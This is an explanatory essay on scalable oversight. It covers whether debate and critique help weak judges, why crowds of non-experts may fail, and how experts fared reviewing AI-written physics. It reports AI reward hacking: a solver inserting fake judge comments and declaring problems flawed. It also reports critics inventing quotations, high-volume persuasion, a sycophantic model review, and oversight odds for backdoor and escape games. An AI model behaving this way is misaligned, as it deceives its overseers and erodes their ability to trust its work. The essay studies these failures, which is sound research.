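The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each kind. In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, with n points. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including the point itself, and these sizes had to add up to a given number s. The proposer's program ruled out an input only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, it learned that the sum is always at least 2n − 1. For three points, the minimum is 3 +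 1 + 1 = 5, so s = 3 is impossible, but the program would not rule it out. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried this input and rejected the program.

In the other problem, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The program contained no such special case, which the judge could have seen by reading the code.

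With only five pairings, it is hard to tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more. Pairings that lacked one also lacked the other, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable. The gain itself is fairly secure on these tasks. In the code pairings, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so extra computing alone does not explain the gain. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is the more damaging error in training. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones.

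Removing the later rounds of argument made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, the later rounds reduce a large dispute to a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to check directly. In these experiments, the critic's first message was often already a leaf, such as a single input that the judge could try.

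The chemist would easily meet the first of the two conditions, since almost any AI that has learned some string theory is better than the chemist at spotting a bad derivation. The second is hard to meet, because the chemist cannot test an objection about the field B and can only treat it as testimony.

Mathematics was an awkward subject for these debates, even with model judges. In trial runs, models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, including on olympiad problems from the previous few months, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong. In most string theory papers, the derivation is the main evidence for the result, so a judge would have to assess the steps as well as the final formula.

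### Training against a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested models that had already finished training. During training, a model can also learn what its particular judge gets wrong. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on predicted human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later found a similar effect with a model as the judge. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human ratings of RLHF with another model's verdicts. Reward hacking means exploiting mistakes in those verdicts to earn a high score. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They knew the answers but used them only for measurement.

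Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and above all to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

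In the debate setup, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the known answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without debate. Accuracy with debate then stayed near its peak. This result matters more because in a field without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had begun to fall and training should stop.

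This success depended on keeping the critic's messages short. In early trials without a word limit, the messages grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting messages to 150 words, but they think critics will learn to fool judges unless something restricts them. The limit is a drawback for difficult subjects, because a string theorist could probably state the flaw in U(1)^496 in 150 words but not explain it to a chemist.

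The critics behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. They invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them. Accuracy improved considerably when the solver could reply, nearly matching what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. So a rebuttal may be useful when a weak judge faces a dishonest critic, even if it adds nothing when a capable judge can check the objection.

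Even a critic that knows the right answer may be unable to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train critics in two ways. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong became accurate, but those rewarded for getting the judge to reach the true verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from. The chemist would probably be harder to guide to the right verdict than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own.

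Other results have been less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a training experiment from the same year, by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They attribute the difference to easier problems and to limits on how much that model could reason. Gould and colleagues imitated the effect of training debaters by generating several candidates and keeping the best. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic further added little. It is too early to say that debate training generally prevents reward hacking. Both training experiments used model judges, and neither repeated Wen and colleagues' test of whether people find the trained model's wrong answers more convincing.

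### How wide a gap debate can bridge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets worse as the overseer falls further behind. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for general ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and a separate rating for its skill in each role of a game. They then fitted lines showing how skill in a role depends on general ability. An overseer whose role rating is 400 points below its opponent's wins 1 time in 11.

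In debates over questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, and more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, which is a good sign for debate. The pattern appeared on two other sets of questions but not on a fourth.

The fitted lines give debate a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. The chance is 13.5% in a game of finding a hidden killer, 10.0% for detecting a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. These chances fall further for stronger systems. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 75% of the time succeed together only 56% of the time.

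Nobody directly observed the 51.7% success rate, and it is less impressive than the comparison with the other games suggests, because a judge who tosses a coin between two debaters is right half the time. The figure also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

One part of Engels and colleagues' model may apply to a chemist judging string theory, although nobody has an Elo rating for such a judge. They assume that a task requires some minimum ability, below which small gains in ability make no difference. Their example is a toddler playing chess, who loses every game. A bright chemist may also be below the minimum for judging a leaf about the gravitino. If so, a better debate format or a more intelligent layperson would change very little.

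### Known answers and new research

A judge can reach the correct verdict without understanding the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments record only the judge's verdict on a solution, with little attention to whether the judge found the actual error. Under that measure, a chemist who rejects U(1)^496 because 496 seems like too many force carriers would be scored as correct. To allow a stricter test, *FindTheFlaws* collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts have marked or described the mistakes. Some of the programming examples include arguments that correctly reject a program but give the wrong reason.

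All the experiments on debate, critique and consultancy described here used questions with known answers, because the experimenters needed those answers to score the judges. None of them asked non-experts to judge a new research result. Even the known answers were not always reliable. On one programming benchmark, the debates exposed cases where the official tests did not match the problem description, and Elasky and colleagues had to produce a corrected version.

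Few experiments have combined human judges with a real expertise gap. Most of the recent work has used models as judges, and the expertise gap is mild when a weaker model can see the whole problem, because it can usually solve some of the problems itself.

| Experiment | Judge's gap | Judges | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, reading | Information (too little time) | People | Known |
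| Bowman and colleagues, exam | Expertise | People | Known |
| Khan and colleagues | Information | People and models | Known |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Information in some tasks, expertise in others | Models | Known |
| New York University project | Expertise | People | Known |
| Wen and colleagues | Information (too little time) | People | Known |
| Rahman and colleagues | Information | People and models | Known |
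| Engels and colleagues | Mostly expertise | Models | Known |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, surgery and Lojban | Expertise | People | Known |
| Elasky and colleagues | Expertise | Models | Known |
| Kenton and colleagues | Expertise | Models | Known |
| Carro and colleagues | Mostly information | People and models | Known |

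## What a crowd of non-experts adds

Most of the experiments with weaker judges scored people one at a time. A developer who can't find one reliable chemist could hire a hundred, show them the same debate about the string theory paper, and take a vote. A vote can be far more accurate than the individual voters, and Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which this happens.

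### The jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that chooses between a right answer and a wrong one by majority vote. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, has two conditions:

- competence, meaning that each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is above 50%;
- independence, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

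If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%. For an odd number n of voters, so that there are no ties, the probability is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
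|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% of the time | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 45% of the time | 41% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

If 101 chemists vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time, even though none of them has learned any string theory. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority will be right only 16% of the time, and adding more chemists makes the majority less accurate.

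Judges can easily be wrong more than half the time. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on approval raised people's error rate to 58.5%. If 101 people voted independently, each with a 58.5% chance of error on every question, the majority would be right about 4% of the time.

A developer who knew that a crowd was usually wrong could do the opposite of what it recommended. But to find this out, the developer would have to test the crowd on questions with known answers, and the crowd might be right about those even if it is usually wrong about new research.

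### Votes that go wrong together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that keeping judges apart makes their votes independent, because people who never influence each other can still share the same evidence, concepts, methods or distractions. A hundred chemists who judge one debate share all of these. They read the same arguments, lack the same training, and probably work under the same time limit.

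The cost of such overlap is easy to calculate. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one vote and ρ the correlation between any two. The share of right votes among n voters then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent voters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that the crowd is worth:

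m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 101 voters and a correlation of 0.2, m is 101/21, so the crowd is equivalent to about 4.8 independent voters. A million voters with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 5, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of five independent voters is right 59% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 independent voters.

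Even 59% may be too optimistic, because the formula measures only how much the vote share varies. How often the majority is right also depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose half of all debates are enlightening and leave each chemist with a 77% chance of being right, while the other half are misleading and leave each with a 33% chance. Each chemist is then right 55% of the time on average, and the correlation between their votes is about 0.2. A majority of 101 chemists will almost always be right after an enlightening debate and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so the crowd is right about half the time, compared with 55% for a single chemist.

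This example also shows why the theorem's two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Averaged over all debates, the chemists are competent, but their votes are correlated. Once everyone has watched a particular debate, their remaining differences may well be independent, but if the debate was misleading, the chemists are no longer competent. Dietrich (2008) argues that no way of defining the probabilities justifies both conditions at once.

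The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition under which larger groups can still do better. Judges must be 67% accurate at least as often as they are 33% accurate, 55% at least as often as 45%, and so on for every pair equally far above and below 50%. The two kinds of debate above violate this condition because one leaves judges at 33% and neither leaves them at 67%. Whether real debates satisfy it depends on whether a capable dishonest debater can mislead judges as strongly as an honest one can enlighten them.

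A developer could reduce the correlation by running several debates. Suppose 100 chemists work in ten groups of ten, and each group watches a separate debate. If votes have a correlation of 0.2 within a group and none between groups, the 100 votes are worth about 36 independent ones. But ten debates between the same two AIs will repeat many of the same arguments, and all the judges still lack the same training. If this leaves a correlation of 0.1 between groups, the 100 votes are worth only about 8.

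### How accurate an outsider is

Whether a vote helps depends first on how often one outsider is right. One measurement comes from GPQA, the test that includes the Diamond questions Xu and colleagues used. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and were right 34% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified in retrospect.

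The outsiders did slightly better than chance, so a vote might help. If they knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest, they would score 34% with four options and 56% with two. The two-option score would be just above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem.

Suppose that 34% of outsiders choose the right option and the rest spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Among 101 independent voters, the right option would get the most votes nearly 90% of the time. But people who don't know an answer rarely guess at random. If one wrong option attracts 40% of them, it will usually beat the right one, and in a crowd of 1,001 it will win almost every time.

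GPQA's wrong options were designed to attract outsiders in this way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on a few GPQA questions, weak AI models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A little knowledge may therefore make judges' errors more alike. Chemists, who know a good deal of physics, might be more vulnerable to this than people who know none.

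GPQA's task differs somewhat from the chemist's. The outsiders had to find the answers themselves, with no AI to point out a mistake, and checking may be easier than answering. On the other hand, nobody was arguing for the wrong options. The questions were also selected to be hard for outsiders. The Diamond set includes only questions that most outsiders got wrong, so a low score on it is weak evidence about outsiders in general. AI systems now do so well on GPQA that Epoch AI considers it saturated. An AI debater would therefore probably know the answer to most of these questions, and the judge would need to work out which debater was giving it.

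In 2010 David Simmons-Duffin, then a doctoral student at Harvard, wrote a program that generates random titles and abstracts from fashionable terms in high-energy physics. He used it to build a game, described in Physics World, in which players try to tell a real paper's title from a generated one. Players were right in 59% of more than 750,000 guesses. The game showed confusing titles more often than others, so the figure is probably a little low.

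If players were 59% accurate on every title, a majority of 101 independent players would be right about 97% of the time. But most players misjudged some titles. *Heterotic on Half-flat*, a real string theory paper from 2004, got only 41 correct guesses out of 153, so adding more players would make the majority more likely to be wrong about it.

Anyone could play, including physicists, so 59% isn't the accuracy of non-experts alone. It does suggest that people learn little from how a title sounds. But players had only a few words to go on, and they were judging whether a title was real, not whether the paper's result was correct. The program that generated the fake titles also wasn't designed to make sense, and an AI that writes a forty-page paper to win approval would leave far fewer clues.

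Laypeople have done better with claims about human behaviour. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether each of 27 prominent findings had held up when other researchers repeated the study. People were right 59% of the time when they saw only a short description, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

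The first figure is the same as in the title game, but it rests on much more useful knowledge. Everyone has spent a lifetime watching how people behave and can ask whether a finding fits that experience. Because people's experiences differ, some of their errors should cancel in a vote. None of this depends on the researchers whose work is being judged. The chemist has no such experience of gravitinos and, during the debate, learns about them almost entirely from the debaters.

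It also matters that people could use the extra information without understanding a study's methods. They could see that stronger evidence made a finding more likely to hold up. In string theory, the nearest equivalent might be telling the chemist that two unrelated methods had both given 317,206,375 for the number of cubic curves on the quintic. A crowd could use such facts well if someone reliable supplied them.

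### Choosing whom to believe

A judge who can't evaluate the arguments may still be able to evaluate the people making them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Debate puts the chemist in this position, with AIs in place of the experts. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

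Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about which expert to trust. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the predicted day. This evidence could be better for AIs than for people, because a developer can test the same model on thousands of settled questions in a week. But the record may not carry over to new research, and further training can change the model. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same record, so it can't help the chemist choose between them.

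A developer could instead record how often critics who make a particular move turn out to be right. If critics who named a specific line had been right in 80% of past debates, and critics who only called an argument unsound had been right in 50%, the chemist would have a reason to trust the first kind more. Training would probably make these records unreliable if it rewarded dishonest critics for naming lines too.

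**Credentials and appraisals.** A doctorate shows that other specialists examined someone's work and found it good enough. An AI's nearest equivalents are test scores and evaluations by outside bodies. These show what a model can do, but a model that could pass a string theory exam might still argue for a false answer in a debate. Someone also has to decide whose evaluations to trust, so the problem of whom to trust remains. If two copies of a model debate each other, their credentials are identical and can't help a judge choose between them.

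**Interests and biases.** People reasonably discount claims by a scientist whose employer profits from the result. In a debate, training rewards each AI for winning, so both have an equally strong incentive to mislead. The chemist therefore has reason to be cautious about both debaters, but not to prefer one. Knowing an AI's incentives is more useful in consultancy, where the chemist can reasonably be suspicious of an AI whose training rewarded approval.

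The chemist could ask ten more AIs what they think. Goldman objected to simply counting supporters, because followers who repeat whatever their leader says add no evidence. Suppose an independent expert is right 80% of the time. Each such expert who supports a claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 80/20, or 4, so three multiply them by 64. Someone who would agree with the first expert whether or not the claim was true leaves the odds unchanged.

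In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that counting supporters is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts doesn't always hold. For example, a follower may have chosen the leader with some care. That argument would not help much with copies of one AI, which didn't choose each other. Models from different companies are a better source of second opinions, but they probably learned from many of the same texts. If those texts included the 2022 lecture notes that count U(1)^496 among the consistent theories, several models could repeat that mistake.

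In a debate between copies of the same model, only the arguments can give a layperson a reason to favour one side. Goldman recognised that a layperson could learn something from arguments without being able to judge their premises. If one expert answers every objection while the other keeps evading them, the layperson can reasonably suspect that the first knows more. A chemist could notice if the debater defending U(1)^496 never responded to the objection about the field B.

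Using two different models would make the other evidence more useful, but a chemist who knows that one model has a much better record may side with it regardless of the arguments. The verdict would then be no better than the stronger model's own answer.

### What fluency is worth

Goldman was wary of treating quick, smooth answers as a sign of expertise, because good debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. But among people, fluency has still been some evidence of expertise, because it usually takes years of study to talk about string theory for an hour without saying anything a specialist would find strange, and few people make that effort to deceive.

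In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the first two of the four experiments, no individual's estimated effect was larger than AI's.

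The researchers then tried to find out where the AI's advantage came from. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after training with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

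Speed and length seem to matter because they leave room for more claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

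Fluency is evidence only to the extent that someone who is right is more likely to be fluent than someone who is wrong. If an AI can defend either side of a string theory dispute equally well, its fluency gives a judge who can't check the claims no evidence about which side is right. A long list of specific, confident points about the B-field would impress a chemist judging the dispute, but the AI could produce one just as easily for the wrong answer.

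The experiment has clear limits as a guide to debate. It measured changes of opinion rather than errors, because policy proposals can't be marked right or wrong. The AI also had no opponent. In a debate, both sides can make dozens of claims and an honest opponent can attack the false ones, so the advantage of making many claims might partly cancel out. A limit on length, like the one Kenton and colleagues put on critics, would still be sensible, but it would only make winning by volume harder and wouldn't help the chemist recognise a false claim.

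A more varied crowd might not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten policy issues, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for those near the bottom quarter in knowledge and 5.4 points for those near the top quarter. If the same AI pushes very different people in the same direction, their votes will be correlated.

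In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who votes immediately after a debate votes when persuasion is strongest. Developers could ask for a second verdict after a delay, though by then the chemist might have forgotten the good arguments as well as the bad ones.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which lets someone do research in a field, from interactional expertise, which lets someone discuss it as its members do, even without the ability to do the research. Collins, who had spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, tested his own interactional expertise. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide,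 and two picked Collins as the physicist.

If specialists can't always tell from written answers whether someone can do the mathematics or only talk about it, a chemist reading a debate has little chance. Current AIs can do much of the mathematics, but a fluent reply doesn't show whether the AI did a calculation to reach it.

Collins and Evans's distinction also suggests better judges than chemists. A science journalist or funding officer who had spent years talking to string theorists might not be able to derive the −495 for the gravitino, but might know which objections researchers take seriously and which papers they have stopped trusting. In the case of U(1)^496, such a person could have heard about the 2010 proof and known that the later lecture notes were wrong. This knowledge comes from long contact with the people in a field, so it would be hard for a crowd to acquire. It would also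 be less useful for superhuman research, where there may be no community that understands the work.

### Fields without an outside test

An outsider can use experts' track records only if some of their successes are visible from outside. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen studies fields where none are, called cognitive islands, in which it takes expertise to recognise expertise. Outsiders have no test that shows who is an expert in such a field, and the field isn't connected to another that has such a test. Moral and aesthetic judgment are plausible examples.

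Nguyen doesn't think outsiders are helpless on a cognitive island, but warns that someone with poor judgment may choose bad experts, learn from them, and then use what they taught to choose the next ones. Each step makes the mistake harder to see. A developer who trained an AI on the chemists' verdicts and then used that AI to teach the chemists string theory could create such a loop. The chemists would become more confident and agree with each other more, which would look like progress.

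Outsiders can judge parts of string theory by their connections to mathematics. For example, physicists predicted the number of cubic curves on the quintic, and mathematicians later confirmed it. This is good evidence that the physicists knew how to count curves. It is much weaker evidence that the approximations in the KKLT construction can be trusted, because making those approximations takes a different skill, which has no comparable test. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence for judging claims about positive vacuum energy.

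The same is likely to be true within a single paper. If an AI is reliably right about the algebra, which others can confirm, the chemist might come to trust its assumptions too. So a developer would do better to keep separate track records for calculations and assumptions than to show the chemist one overall score for the AI.

### The case for crowds

Some philosophers would still rather trust a large crowd than a few selected judges. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) propose replacing journal review, which usually relies on one to three referees per paper. Authors would instead post papers online, where anyone could review them publicly. They expect this to produce more reviews per paper and use the jury theorem to argue that more reviews will lead to better verdicts.

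Arvan and colleagues defend the competence condition by arguing that anyone who supports journal review already accepts it. If researchers were no better than chance at recognising good papers, journals might as well choose papers by lottery. If reviewers are competent, larger groups are more reliable. When each reviewer is right 51% of the time, a group of 100 reaches the wrong verdict with probability 0.38 and ties with probability 0.08. For 100,000 reviewers, the chance of a wrong verdict is about one in 10 billion. Arvan and colleagues admit that such numbers are wildly unrealistic, but five reviewers have an advantage over three for the same reason.

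They prove similar results for reviewers who give scores. If each score equals the paper's true quality plus a random error with variance σ², the average of n independent scores has an error variance of σ²/n. Averaging four reviewers halves the typical error, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. In a further version, reviewers also differ in what they value, such as novelty or careful method. These biases also average out if they are independent and don't lean in a common direction.

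Open review could give readers more reviews without making more work for reviewers. If three journals each obtain two reviews of a paper and reject it, a fourth will usually ignore all six and ask for two more, but under open review readers could see all eight.

This is a good argument for using more string theorists, but a weak one for using a crowd of chemists. The fact that journals rely on researchers is a reason to think researchers are competent, but not that people outside the field are. Chemists might also share a bias, such as being impressed by confident introductions, and averaging their judgments wouldn't remove it.

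Arvan and colleagues' examples also depend on specialists. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist with no academic post, proposed a theory of everything based on E8, the exceptional group that also appears in anomaly cancellation. Physicists discussed it on blogs, Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi examined it in a paper, and the field concluded that it was flawed. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians debated possible gaps for years. Both cases needed someone who could find a specific flaw and explain it, and a vote would have added little.

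Arvan and colleagues nevertheless want to let anyone review anything, because outsiders may notice what a small group of specialists has stopped questioning. They would guard against uninformed or organised voting by publishing two averages, one for everyone and one for a list of between 20 and 100 recognised specialists in each subfield. If the two differed widely, readers would know that at least one was misleading. They would also publish the median, which stays reliable as long as fewer than half the scores have been manipulated.

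A developer could borrow this idea for the forty-page paper. A few string theorists and a hundred chemists could judge the same debates, at first on questions with known answers. The comparison would show which kinds of leaf the chemists judge well, such as the dimension of SO(32). The developer could then give those to the crowd and save the specialists' time for the rest. This would avoid counting the chemists' votes on questions where each of them is more likely to be wrong than right, since the jury theorem implies that adding such votes makes the majority less accurate.

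A crowd can also search for errors instead of voting. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Among 101 people, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰¹, or about 87%. On average, about two people would notice it, and in a vote the rest would outnumber them. A system that asked for specific objections could pass theirs to someone able to check them.

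If the error is a wrong sum, any of the other chemists could check it, so a search would probably work very well. A search is less promising for the missing condition in U(1)^496, because the chance that a given chemist notices it may be close to zero rather than 2%. In that case, even a very large crowd would probably miss it. An open crowd has a better chance because it might include someone who knows supersymmetry, but the others would then need a reason to believe that person over everyone who saw nothing wrong.

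## How experts have fared with AI-written mathematics and physics

When a crowd reports a flaw in a string theory paper, someone who knows the field has to confirm it. Since late 2025, specialists have judged several pieces of research that AI systems wrote or helped write, with mixed success. Sometimes they had far more to read than they had time for, and sometimes they read a short paper carefully and still missed what was wrong with it. Hiring more reviewers would help with the lack of time, but might do little to catch errors that specialists miss even when they read carefully.

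Experts can also succeed in checking AI-written work. In January 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It was easy to state, but he and his collaborators had been unable to solve it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week analyzing the proof, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Strominger wasn't sure he could have solved the problem himself without unlimited time, so in a week the experts checked a result they might never have produced themselves. But they had only one result to check, they had chosen the problem, and their names were going on the paper.

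### A physics paper that passed peer review

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu announced what he thought was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. *Physics Letters B* had accepted it after peer review. In the article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics is compatible with relativity. In such a version, the rule for how a system changes depends on the system's current state, which it doesn't in ordinary, linear quantum mechanics.

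GPT-5 suggested a way to test such theories. Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the slicing. Take two points x and y that are too far apart for light to pass between them in time. Moving the slice forward a little at x and then at y must lead to the same state Ψ as doing it in the opposite order:

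[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0.

Hsu worked out what this condition requires of a nonlinear theory and applied it to three examples. In the simplest, which follows an idea of Steven Weinberg's, the energy at each point depends on the average value of some quantity at that point. In the other two, it also depends on averages at other points, and both fail the condition. Weinberg's version meets the condition if operations at distant points don't interfere with each other, but Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property, which would rule out that version too.

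Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the test detects nonlocality instead of nonlinearity. It rejects theories in which the energy at one point depends directly on what is happening at another, whether or not those theories are linear.

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

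A test for nonlinearity should not give the same results in both columns. Physicists have also known since the early 1990s that local nonlinear theories like Weinberg's allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Bob's particle has an extra energy term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is its spin (+1 or −1), ⟨Z⟩ is the average of Z, and λ is a constant. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is 0, so the term is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's is down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term immediately becomes nonzero, however far away Bob is. GPT-5's test can't detect this because it involves neither entanglement nor measurement.

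Oppenheim, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, did not see this immediately. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he first wrote that he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, but that it was unnecessary because the question already had an answer. On 7 December he added that the test had nothing to do with the problem it was meant to solve. Hsu had published on nonlinear quantum mechanics in 2014, so an author who knew the subject, the journal's reviewers and, at first, a specialist critic all missed the error. The paper is a few pages long and most of its algebra is not in dispute, so lack of time is unlikely to explain why they missed it.

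AI reviewers did no better. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes using some AI models to propose steps and others to check them. Oppenheim later asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the finished paper, and none found the flaw until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1's review did note that the paper contributed nothing new. Gemini's review called it a breakthrough, but Gemini reversed that assessment as soon as Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work, so its verdict gives a judge very little evidence.

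Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post. He pointed out that a more recent theory, which David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed to avoid faster-than-light influences, fails the new test, so the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also thought the question was worth revisiting with quantum field theory. His reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the paper was unnecessary, but it doesn't answer the objection about locality, because a test for nonlocality would reject Kaplan and Rajendran's theory anyway.

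The physicist Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, was kinder to the paper but found a further problem with it. He accepted Oppenheim's point, but called the central idea neat and thought the result about Kaplan and Rajendran's theory might be useful. He then pointed to a 1999 paper in which Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the usual mathematics breaks down when a quantum field evolves between arbitrary slices of spacetime, even for the simplest kind of field. The equation Hsu started from might therefore not be well defined. More than a hundred papers cite the 1999 result, but GPT-5 had not connected it with the problem. Hsu answered that Torre and Varadarajan's result is about evolution from one slice to a distant one, whereas his test is about tiny changes to a single slice.

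In February, Lajos Diósi's comment on Hsu's paper (2026) rejected its main claim for a different reason. Diósi argued that nonlinear evolution leaves operations at distant points as independent as they were before. If so, Weinberg's version would pass the test, and its predictions would not depend on the slicing. Kajuri had suspected the same. Diósi agrees that measurements on entangled particles would still allow faster-than-light signals, but he considers this a separate matter, while Oppenheim counts it as a violation of relativity. In September, Diósi gave a more general version of his argument in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026).

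The two critics agree that Hsu's argument fails but disagree about what he should have concluded. If a sandwiching experiment had used this paper, the expert panel could probably have marked it as unsound, but might not have agreed on which step a non-expert should have objected to.

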